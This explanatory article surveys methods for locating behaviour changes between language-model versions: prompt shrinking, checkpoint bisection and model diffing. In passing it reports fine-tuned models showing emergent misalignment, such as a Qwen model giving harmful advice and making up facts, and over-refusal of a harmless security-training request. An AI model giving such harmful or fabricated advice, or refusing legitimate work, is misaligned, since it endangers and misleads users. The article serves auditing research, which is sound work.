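Many prompts include a few worked examples of the task, which is called few-shot prompting. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shrank a 1,749-character set of examples that showed models how to turn requests for Python code into logical expressions. They kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same expressions for two test requests in each of two runs. The logical symbols and labels tended to remain, while explanations of how one example related to the next were mostly deleted.

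Two matching runs were too weak a test, because a prompt that works 70% of the time passes two checks in a row about half the time. The researchers later ran each shortened prompt ten times. With moderate randomness, only three of the six models reproduced the original output every time.

| | Refusals | Contract audit | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit deleted | sentence, then word | cited paragraph | string within the examples |
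| Oracle | judge model detects a refusal | known correct answer | same logical output as the full examples |
| Samples per candidate | one | several, number not reported | two if the first matches |
| Models | six, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5 | not named | six, with 8 to 72 billion weights |
| Reduction | to a short phrase | 502 paragraphs to 21, then to 3 | 65% of characters on average (38% to 87%) |
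| Cost | 11 calls for short prompts, 18 for longer ones | 28 runs | not reported |

The searches use little compute mainly because they take so few samples. That is reasonable for a behaviour that a model shows nearly every time, but versions often differ in how frequently a behaviour occurs.

### An oracle for two versions

To find out what an update changed, the investigator must shorten the prompt while preserving the difference in behaviour between the two versions. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the rates at which the old and new versions show the behaviour on input x. A shortened input preserves the difference only if p_new(x) is high and p_old(x) is low, and the investigator has to estimate both rates by sampling.

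In the invented example of the company whose assistant began telling people with chest pain to wait, the starting prompt is "I'm 58 and on holiday. I have mild chest pain and I'm short of breath. What should I do?" The company tests whether the answer advises waiting. It deletes phrases first and then words, and samples each version of the model 20 times on each shortened prompt. It accepts the shortened prompt if the new version advises waiting at least 12 times and the old version at most 4 times. These counts are also invented.

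| Candidate | New version | Old version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| full prompt | 16 | 1 | start |
| I'm 58 and on holiday. I have mild chest pain | 17 | 1 | keep |
| I'm 58 and on holiday | 0 | 0 | reject |
| I have mild chest pain | 16 | 2 | keep |
| I have | 0 | 0 | reject |
| mild chest pain | 15 | 3 | keep |
| mild | 0 | 0 | reject |
| chest pain | 2 | 1 | reject |
| chest | 0 | 0 | reject |
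| pain | 3 | 3 | reject |
| mild pain | 18 | 17 | reject |
| mild chest | 4 | 2 | reject, stop |

The row for "mild pain" shows why the test has to include the old version. The new version advised waiting 18 times out of 20, so someone who sampled only that version would have accepted this candidate and ended the search. But the old version also advised waiting, which is sensible for a mild pain, so this input has nothing to do with the update.

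Repeated sampling matters just as much. Suppose both versions advise waiting 30% of the time on some fragment. If each version answered only once, the new one would advise waiting and the old one would not in 21% of tests, even though nothing had changed. Under the company's rule, this false difference would appear in about one in 800 tests.

Testing the twelve candidates takes 480 answers, and detecting smaller differences requires more. To detect a gap as large as the one in Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical study (29.0% against 10.8%) four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an investigator would need about 75 answers from each version for every candidate, or 1,800 answers for all twelve.

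Programmers already use an oracle of this kind on ordinary software. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C. A test fails if the original and the translation give different outputs, and delta debugging shortens the failing tests before a model tries for the last time to repair the translation. With shortened tests, GPT-4o-mini's translations matched the originals on 72% of test inputs on average, compared with 59% with the full tests. The other three models also improved. This suggests that an input that isolates a difference can help locate its cause, at least when both programs are deterministic and the repairer can read the code.

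### Finding a prompt to start from

The search cannot begin without an input on which the versions differ. One way to find one is to change existing inputs in ways that should not affect the answer. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) did this for four versions of a text classifier from the BERT family, whose models are much smaller than current chatbots. The three updates between versions were retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely).

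The tool Alteron keeps only the inputs that both versions classify correctly. It then applies ten kinds of change, such as adding spaces, introducing typing errors or inserting a negation, each with a rule about what should happen to the label. If the new version satisfies a rule much less often than the old one, Alteron reports a regression. In 81 comparisons it found 16 regressions, of which 11 were serious enough to block a release. Distillation produced the most, while quantization produced only one.

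One regression appeared in a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised accuracy on the original inputs from 46% to 73%, so a test of overall accuracy would have shown only an improvement. But on the 7,513 inputs that both versions got right, the share of labels that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

Pairs like these are a good starting point for shrinking inputs, although Hossain and colleagues did not shrink any. Both versions handle the original correctly, and only the new version fails on the altered copy. The two texts differ by a few characters, so Zeller's algorithm for narrowing the gap between a working and a failing input would need few steps.

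With such rules, a tester finds only the effects of changes they thought to make. All 16 regressions came from changes to spacing, capitals and spelling, and none from the rules about meaning. Rules are also harder to write for medical advice than for a fixed set of labels. The investigator can instead run both versions on many real prompts and pick the prompts where the two versions differ most. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so the investigator should sample new responses to the chosen prompts before shrinking them.

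No published experiment seems to have shrunk a prompt while preserving a difference between two versions of a language model. Zhu and colleagues come closest for changed prompts, since they ran the audit before and after each repair, but they had shrunk a case that failed rather than a case where the two versions differed. For faults in serving software, *EKKA*, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, compares the faulty system with a reference implementation known to be correct, which serves as the old version. The method remains untested on narrow fine-tunes, broad post-training and newly pretrained language models.

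### Failing for a different reason

A shortened input may fail because of something other than the original fault. Entin and colleagues give the example of a program with one bug that makes it crash on "abc" and another that makes it crash on "ab". Delta debugging reduces "abc" to "ab", which hides the first bug. They therefore use full inputs in the early rounds of repair and shortened ones only in the last.

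Shrinking a refused prompt can also remove the context that made it harmless. One user in Zhou and colleagues' data asks how to write a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the minimal fragment that is still refused is "create misleading". Refusing the full request is a mistake because the email is for training, but the fragment doesn't mention training, so refusing it may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that different parts of a prompt can trigger refusals through different mechanisms, and they call the fragment a sufficient trigger, not the root cause.

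The best safeguard is to change only the fragment in the full prompt and sample both model versions again. If their behaviour no longer differs, the fragment also mattered in the original prompt. Even without this check, the two-version oracle rules out some false leads, as it did with "mild pain".

### Text that nobody would write

Deletion soon produces text unlike anything a user would type, and models can behave oddly on it. In the classic demonstration, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important to a model's prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When they had cut the question to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

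People could make little sense of the shortened questions, and their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. Given a shortened question and one with random words deleted, they chose the shortened question only 54% of the time. Feng and colleagues attributed the problem to the model being overconfident when inputs were unlike its training data. When they trained the model to be unsure about shortened questions, the average length of those questions grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

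These models were far simpler than today's assistants, which can ask what the user means. How an investigator removes words still matters, though. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used seven language models to study methods that rank the words of an input by importance. They kept the top fifth of the words and checked whether these preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. For one Llama 3.2 model, the chosen words beat the random ones 86% of the time when the researchers deleted everything else, but only 43% of the time, worse than chance, when they replaced everything else with words from other texts. Most results were more stable, but switching between deletion and replacement changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons.

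Both of their controls would work for a minimal prompt. An investigator can replace the unwanted words instead of deleting them, and check whether random fragments of the same length separate the two versions equally well.

Deleting larger, more natural units also helps, because even a 1-minimal result can be long if the unit of deletion is poorly chosen. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDidact*, started with a 95-kilobyte C program that crashed a compiler. Deleting bytes took 232,803 tests and could not get below 45,061 bytes. Their tool, which infers words and bracketed groups from how the failure responds to small edits, reached 151 bytes in 3,023 tests. In a prompt, the corresponding units would be phrases and clauses, and deleting those also leaves more readable text.

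Deleting parts of a prompt can create differences between two versions, and comparing the versions cancels out only the oddities they share. Alfageeh and colleagues gave each model's shortened examples to the other five models. With randomness turned off, the examples shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked perfectly in that model but produced no valid output in any of the others, although the full examples had worked in all six. Two versions of the same model should usually be more alike than these six models were, but a gap that appears only on a three-word fragment is still weak evidence about what users will see.

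### From minimal inputs to a description

Even a sound minimal input is only one case, so it can't establish a general rule. "Mild chest pain" fits the tester's sentence about emergencies that users call mild, but it would fit equally well if the new version gave worse advice about chest pain whenever a message contained no question.

The first improvement is to add more cases, from starting prompts that differ in subject and wording. Entin and colleagues remove duplicates from their minimal tests and look for patterns in the rest. When a test shrinks to nothing, the cause is usually that COBOL gives variables a starting value and the C translation doesn't. Engineers can infer this because they know how the two languages differ, but nobody knows how two sets of weights differ.

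Zhou and colleagues collected 994 minimal fragments from prompts that GPT-5 refused. They grouped the fragments by meaning and had GPT-5 name the 15 groups, which include "Data Surveillance" and "Fake Documents". These names describe what the triggers are about, but readers can't tell from them which requests about surveillance the model will refuse.

In another experiment, they had a model write new, harmless prompts around the fragments and measured how often the tested model refused them. Qwen3 30B refused 29.6% of the prompts built around one fragment, almost the same as its rate on the original benchmark (29.4%). Each fragment had triggered a refusal on its own, so the surrounding text must often have prevented one. The rule "the model refuses prompts that contain this phrase" would therefore be wrong about 70% of the time. With two fragments per prompt, the refusal rate rose only to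 37.9%.

A description therefore needs to cover the conditions that switch the behaviour off. The candidates rejected during the search provide some evidence about these conditions, because they are near misses. In the illustration, "chest pain" and "mild pain" each failed to separate the versions, which suggests that the behaviour changes only when the prompt contains both a serious symptom and a word that plays it down. A person or a language model can use the accepted and rejected inputs to propose a one-sentence description, a task that some researchers now give to AI agents.

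The new prompts that test this description should be of ordinary length. Some should meet its conditions, and others should narrowly miss them, such as a message about severe chest pain or one about a mild headache. Without the near misses, a description as vague as "the new version gives worse medical advice" could pass the test.

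## Studies of training checkpoints: when a behaviour appeared

Developers who saved checkpoints during training can test when a model began to respond to the words identified by shortening a prompt. They put the same questions to each checkpoint and look for the first that gives the new answer. This requires a series of checkpoints leading from the old version to the new one, which fine-tuning and other post-training can provide. A newly pretrained model does not descend from the old version, so its developers can only search the checkpoints from its own training.

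Most published evidence comes from the pretraining of small open models. The main source is Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, whose makers published 154 checkpoints from each training run.

### Bisection when the behaviour is a rate

Suppose the company with the medical assistant saved 256 checkpoints during a fine-tune. The original model advises waiting in 2% of emergencies, and the last checkpoint does so in 12%. If the rate jumped at one checkpoint and stayed high, the company can find that checkpoint by bisection in eight steps.

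At each step, the company must decide which of the two rates a checkpoint has. It can ask 135 questions and classify the checkpoint as "after" if at least 8 answers advise waiting. A checkpoint with a 2% rate reaches 8 by chance 0.6% of the time, and one with a 12% rate falls short equally often. Over eight steps, the risk of at least one error is just under 5%, and the search takes 1,080 answers. The calculation assumes independent answers, so the company should ask many different questions instead of repeating a few.

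Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study the general problem using a row of coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The task is to find where the chance of heads crosses a threshold. The simple solution is to repeat each test, as the company does. Their algorithm starts by treating every position as equally likely to be the crossing point. It tests the position that splits the probability in half, and adjusts the probabilities after every flip rather than discarding half the row. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips as their algorithm. They report an advantage from about a thousand positions upwards, so repetition is good enough for 256 checkpoints.

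Neither method can find a sharp onset if the behaviour appeared gradually, and Gretta and Price accept any position close enough to the threshold as correct. Suppose the rate climbs evenly from 2% to 12% over 100 checkpoints. The company's rule would then classify a checkpoint as "after" 17% of the time if its rate is 4%, 57% if it is 6%, and 85% if it is 8%. These rates span 40 checkpoints, and repeated searches could end almost anywhere among them. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because neighbouring checkpoints differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that difference 80% of the time would take nearly 900,000 answers from each. The company should report a range and the threshold it used.

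A temporary dip is more dangerous because the search doesn't reveal it. Suppose the bad advice begins at checkpoint 60, disappears from 120 to 135, and then returns permanently. The search tests checkpoint 128 first, finds the old rate of bad advice, and discards everything earlier. It ends at 136, which is 76 checkpoints too late, even though all eight test results were correct.

### Scanning the whole series

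Asking all 256 checkpoints 135 questions each would take 34,560 answers, 32 times as many as the bisection. A scan can use far fewer answers if the company looks for a change across the whole series (change-point detection) instead of classifying each checkpoint separately.

A scan with four answers per checkpoint takes about as much work as the bisection. Four answers give almost no information about a single checkpoint, but ten neighbouring checkpoints give 40 answers, of which about five should advise waiting if the behaviour is present and about one if it is not. The scan would therefore locate a jump to within roughly ten checkpoints and would probably also reveal the dip in the example. The company could then sample more heavily around the jump.

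Different detectors can disagree widely, however. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words. At each checkpoint they tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. They recorded a gap δ, which is positive when the model finds the grammatical sentences more surprising than the ungrammatical ones. One of their detectors chooses the checkpoint t with the largest value of

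|mean of δ after t − mean of δ up to t|.

The other detector divides the series so that the values within each part are as similar as possible. For one contrast, involving causative verbs, the first detector located the change at step 30,000 of 30,800 and the second at step 8,200. For the nine contrasts that the model learned late, the average was step 20,367 with the first detector and step 6,994 with the second.

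The first formula is probably part of the problem, because near either end of the series one of the two means comes from only a few checkpoints, so noise can easily make the difference large. Standard versions of this test give such splits less weight. Manna and colleagues prefer the first detector because it separates their categories of contrast more clearly, but that doesn't show that its dates are right.

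### Sudden onsets

Researchers have studied the onset of copying more than that of any other behaviour. A model that has seen the sequence A B C and then sees A B again can predict C by looking up what came next the first time. *Induction heads* do this. They are a kind of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a series of models in which these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Earlier checkpoints relied on how common each token was, and their predictions did not improve when a sequence was repeated.

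*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports an equally sudden onset in five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million weights. The test measures how much better a model predicts a random sequence when it occurs a second time. The gain was almost nothing, 0.022 nats, after 1.07 billion training tokens. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, it was 9.7 nats, which means that the repetition made the right token about 16,000 times more probable.

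Induction heads build on a simpler head, which attends to the token just before the current one. At 1.07 billion tokens this precursor scored 0.37, about ten times its baseline, but the models could not yet copy. Howe then applied the same rules to two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first, the precursor was present at 8 billion tokens and copying passed the threshold at 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion, could copy. Copying could have begun at any point between those two checkpoints, since a search can't be more precise than the checkpoint spacing.

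For this one ability, part of the mechanism appears before the behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical study left open whether this happens. But the precursor does not guarantee copying. Howe trained ten small models on an artificial language that rewarded attention to the previous token, while preventing them from learning to copy, and the precursor formed in all ten.

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) examines 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and reports a later jump, in the number of *retrieval heads*. To count these, Bayram hid a passphrase in a long text, asked for it at the end, and looked for heads whose attention peaked on the passphrase. The model had about 100 of them for the first 2,014 billion tokens of training, then about three and a half times as many, between 300 and 449. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in the finished model reduced its accuracy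 at finding passphrases from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

The retrieval heads clearly matter, but the series shows when their number changed, not when the model's answers did. The count also depends heavily on the test. With other sets of texts, Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model.

This series also contains a real dip after the jump at step 480,000. The checkpoint at step 700,000 had only 112 retrieval heads, while its neighbours had 300 to 400. A bisection that tested this checkpoint would have put the onset at least 220,000 steps too late. Bayram's detector was unaffected because it looks for a lasting crossing of the midpoint between the low and high levels.

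### Behaviours that fade or never arrive

In Pythia-70m, the smallest of the public models that Howe tested, the induction score rose to 0.93 and then fell to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. A tester who bisects the checkpoints up to that point, counting the ability as present when the score is above 0.5, would find that the first and last checkpoints both fail. The search could not start, and the tester would conclude that nothing had changed. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would return the checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, and the tester would miss the decline. Bisection can find where the score fell only if the tester already knows of an intermediate checkpoint where it was high.

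Declines like this are common in small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia with new random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. Including the original models, there were ten runs at each size. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell at every size except the largest, which has 410 million weights.

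Whether a change is monotone can depend on the measure. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints, including some from 18 models they trained themselves with three architectures. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences. Early in training, these probabilities followed how common each word was, and later they depended more on the words just before it.

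The phases came in the same order in every model, though their timing varied. Bisection could easily miss the influence of word frequency, which rises and then falls, but is much better suited to the influence of five-word sequences, which rises and then levels off. Even then, one odd checkpoint can mislead a search, and Michaelov and colleagues found one at step 256,000 of a GPT-2 run.

Manna and colleagues' model got 24 of the 67 grammatical contrasts wrong both early in training and at the end, including the contrast between "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". These contrasts have no onset of correct behaviour to search for. None of the 67 went from right to wrong, which is mildly encouraging for bisection, but the classification uses averages over the first and last 30% of checkpoints and would hide shorter reversals.

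The step at which a behaviour appears in one training run may also not hold for other runs. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds, and they learned to copy within a fairly narrow range, from step 5,650 to step 7,400. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) tested the Pythia models, with ten seeds per size, on a different copying task in which they had to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some models learned it much later than others, and some never did.

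The 410-million-weight runs were especially uneven. Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics to divide each run into phases. At 160 million weights, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every run. At 410 million, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even after excluding two runs whose performance suddenly collapsed. Those two runs had begun to look abnormal long before their scores fell.

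Bisection is therefore a sound choice for a behaviour that appears within a few checkpoints and then stays, but the tester usually can't know in advance whether a behaviour will do this. A sensible compromise is to test every sixteenth checkpoint first and bisect only the interval where the rate changes. For the company's 256 checkpoints, this takes 20 tests, or 2,700 answers at 135 per test. Keeping the total error under 5% takes somewhat more answers. This method would reveal any dip that lasts at least 16 checkpoints.

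The threshold should also be an absolute number chosen beforehand. Howe first defined the onset as half of each run's highest score, but a single outlying checkpoint late in one run made that definition useless.

### What a located checkpoint is good for

If the developers recorded the order of the training data, they can use the checkpoint where a behaviour first appears to identify exactly what the model was trained on just before the change. This can still be a lot of text. Later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens.

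Nobody can read all the training data, so researchers estimate which examples had the most influence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates this for each interval between public checkpoints, using samples of the actual training data and without retraining the model. Researchers can use such estimates to help choose what to remove in an experiment, but they still need to run the experiment.

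The checkpoints just before and after a behaviour appears are also useful to compare, because they are nearly identical. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* follows one 410-million-weight model whose probability of giving the right number rose abruptly from near zero to about 0.6. The researchers copied attention patterns, one head at a time, from the checkpoint after the rise into the one before it. Copying the patterns of two heads recovered most of the improvement.

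This is the same kind of intervention as Ciaperoni and colleagues' patching of layer 22, but the result is more specific because it identifies two heads, and their attention patterns show which earlier numbers they attend to. Crosscoders trained on a series of checkpoints can also track such internal changes. None of this explains why training produced the two patterns when it did.

### The data at the onset may not be the cause

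It is tempting to assume that the model changed because of something it had just read. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a strong reason for doubt. They trained small models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). Induction heads formed after about

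N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. The correlation between the predicted and observed values was 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The formula is not exact. For Pythia's settings it gives about 0.8 billion tokens, and Howe found almost no sign of induction at 1.07 billion.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how much of the text contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition produced stronger heads, and too little produced none, but the amount had no significant effect on when heads formed. The five sets of Pythia checkpoints in Howe's study share the same batch and context sizes, which would explain why they all began to copy at the same checkpoint. A search for a special trigger in the text at 2.1 billion tokens would probably find none.

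The most direct test is to train again with different data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this with four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each training sequence from around the time the induction heads appeared had contributed to those heads. The sequences that contributed most were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. They then repeated the training with the original seeds and settings, either ignoring these sequences or showing them more often.

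Ignoring the top sequences, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads or weakened them for a time. Showing these sequences more often made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. This is good evidence that repetitive text helps produce induction heads.

However, this result is not evidence that something triggered the onset, and three further results are evidence against a trigger. The influential sequences were spread evenly over training, not concentrated when the heads formed. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random sequences. The heads also continued to develop when the model was not trained on 95% of the sequences in that window.

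Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form once the model has read enough text, and that repetitive text only makes them form sooner. They also call the top sequences necessary for the heads, which is too strong, since models trained without them eventually reached similar scores. However, when Howe trained ten models on text with no repetition at all, none learned to copy. So repetition is a cause of copying, but it acts throughout training, and a search limited to the onset could easily miss it.

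Retraining can also test whether a mechanism causes a behaviour. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Changing when the head forms tests whether its formation produced the ability. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models' general ability to use earlier context rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the repetitive text might have affected both independently.

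The effect of a training example can depend on when the model sees it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Examples about dogs helped it learn about sparrows during the first stage, since both are animals, but hindered it during the second. Leaving out an example for a short period had the greatest effect at the stage where the researchers had estimated its influence would peak.

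Looking for similar shifts in a language model required retraining a 14-million-weight Pythia model and saving it every 100 steps, because the public checkpoints were too far apart. Anyone who expects to search a training run later should save checkpoints more often than usual.

For fine-tuning, the closest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which models learned the internal directions behind misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In related work by Arnold and Lörch, the change in behaviour came well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights to change. In that case, using bisection to find the checkpoint where harmful answers appeared would point to data that the model was trained on too late to have started the change.

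Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that an investigator can test directly whether the suspected examples caused the behaviour. The investigator can go back to a checkpoint well before the behaviour appeared, remove those examples from the remaining data, and continue training. For comparison, they should do a second run with the same number of random examples removed, and repeat both runs with several seeds. For broad post-training, no one seems to have published an experiment that both locates when a behaviour appeared and retrains the model in this way. Developers do track behaviour during such training, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins, but this tracking shows only when the behaviour changed.

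## Experiments that compare the outputs of two versions

To discover changes in behaviour that no existing test covers, researchers give both versions the same prompts, compare the answers and describe the recurring differences in words. Many updates introduce such changes. Shrinking a prompt or searching a series of checkpoints cannot discover them, because both methods need a test for the behaviour, so researchers must already know which behaviour changed. Comparing answers in this way is one form of *model diffing*, the general name for methods that find differences between two models.

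There are two working designs. Kempf and colleagues compare the two versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts, while Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes AI agents that write new prompts as they learn more about the versions. Both designs produce descriptions that other people can check, but neither shows what caused a change.

### Putting an impression into words

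*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for scales on which two models' answers differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o spotted possible scales by reading a few pairs of answers at a time. Two other models then judged each pair. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

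The average over all prompts is the *separability score*. Dunlap and colleagues dropped any scale that scored below 0.05 and any on which the two judges hardly agreed. They then looked for new scales in the pairs of answers that the remaining scales did not separate. With the scales found for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, they predicted which model had written which answer with 80% accuracy.

VibeCheck also compares its findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators listed ten ways ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The method found most of these but missed two, including that ChatGPT may make up facts. A judge model can identify tone and layout from the answer alone, but detecting an invented fact requires knowledge of the real one.

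### A fixed set of prompts

Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled one answer per prompt from each version. Their method then has four steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences, noting which version shows each property more strongly.
2. The researchers replace the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. They convert each difference into a vector that represents its meaning and group similar vectors into clusters.
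3. Gemini summarises each cluster in one sentence, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. Whichever version accounts for most of the differences in a cluster becomes the subject of the sentence. If its share is below 65%, the researchers discard the cluster.

They compared this with a method from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, in this case 65,536 features with labels such as "mentions of dogs". The internal activity comes from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which only reads the answers, so the method works even if the two versions are available only through a company's interface. The researchers calculate the share of each version's answers in which each feature is active. They then select the features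 with the largest gaps between versions, and a language model turns these into sentences.

Jiang and colleagues had shown the reading model only the answers. Kempf and colleagues used the same method but included the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" means something very different if the user asked about hurting a friend.

### Frequency and accuracy

Each method produces a list of sentences saying that one version does something more than the other. To test a sentence, Kempf and colleagues use 500 prompts that played no part in the search. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the two answers to a prompt in random order and decides which one shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. The researchers don't tell it which version the sentence names. For a hypothesis h, the verdict J on a prompt is 1 if the judge picks the version that h names, −1 if it picks the other version,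 and 0 if it picks neither. Then

frequency(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / 500

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0).

Frequency is how often the behaviour appears. Accuracy is how often it points to the right version when it appears, so guessing would give about 50%.

Earlier work used a single score. Jiang and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more often the judge saw the behaviour in one version than in the other, and the separability score in VibeCheck is also an average of this kind. In the notation above, such a score is the share of prompts with J = 1 minus the share with J = −1, which equals

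combined(h) = frequency(h) × (2 × accuracy(h) − 1).

Kempf and colleagues give an example of how this score misleads. Suppose one behaviour appears on 10% of prompts and always indicates the right version, while another appears on every prompt and indicates the right version 55% of the time. Both score 0.1, although the first is a rare but reliable difference and the second is barely better than chance.

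The problem also affects their real results. The combined scores in this table are calculated from their published accuracy and frequency figures. The first three rows describe a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the last two describe a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| What the new version does more | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
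| Qwen: makes up facts and details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Qwen: gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gemini: uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 |
| Gemini: presents information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |

Sorting the Qwen results by combined score would put the harmful advice at the bottom, and VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05 would remove it from the list.

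### What the fixed prompts revealed

The Qwen model has 7 billion weights, and its fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The perfect accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%.

The low frequency is probably due more to the prompts than to the model, since few WildChat users ask for something that invites dangerous advice. The frequency also depends on the wording. The method based on sparse autoencoders produced a broader sentence, about advice that is "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful, or goes against common best practices", which had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%. Three other models rated how interesting each finding would be to a practitioner. They gave the narrow wording 2.67 out of 5 and the broad one 4.33, so a good rating may depend heavily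 on phrasing.

Only the method based on language models detected the most obvious change in the Qwen model, a drop in average answer length from 495.8 tokens to 68.1.

The Gemini comparison is closer to what a customer faces when a supplier updates a product. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the preview from September 2025. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, and less continuous prose. The researchers confirmed the increase in tables and equations by counting formatting marks. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively. The judge had put the frequency of the difference in table use at 11.4%, close to the measured rise. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on visible features like this one.

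The descriptions were less reliable for most of the differences between the two releases. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the method based on language models and 72.3% for the one based on sparse autoencoders, while both methods exceeded 87% on the fine-tuned models. Accuracy on narrow fine-tunes is therefore too high an estimate of how well these methods describe an ordinary product update.

Overall, the two methods performed about equally well. Jiang and colleagues had reported that sparse autoencoders found larger differences than language models did, but they used a combined score and weaker competing methods. They also found their approach two to eight times cheaper. The methods differ mainly in the kind of sentence they produce. For the preview, one produced "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other produced a sentence about more "pipe (|) and hyphen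 (-) characters". Most readers would prefer the sentence about tables, but the one about characters is easier to check with a program.

Jiang and colleagues applied their method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more common from one generation to the next. Each generation discussed trade-offs in more of its answers than the one before. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also began to end answers with personalised offers to explore a detail further. Comparing only two versions would not show whether such a change happened in one release or over several.

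### Where the versions disagree most

Kempf and colleagues also tried to find differences without reading whole answers. They took an answer that one version had written and fed it to both versions. At each token they compared the probabilities that the versions gave to the possible next tokens, using the score

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The entropies H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each version is. Dividing by them gives higher scores to places where both versions are confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring places, the researchers had each version write 20 short continuations and asked a language model what distinguished one version's continuations from the other's.

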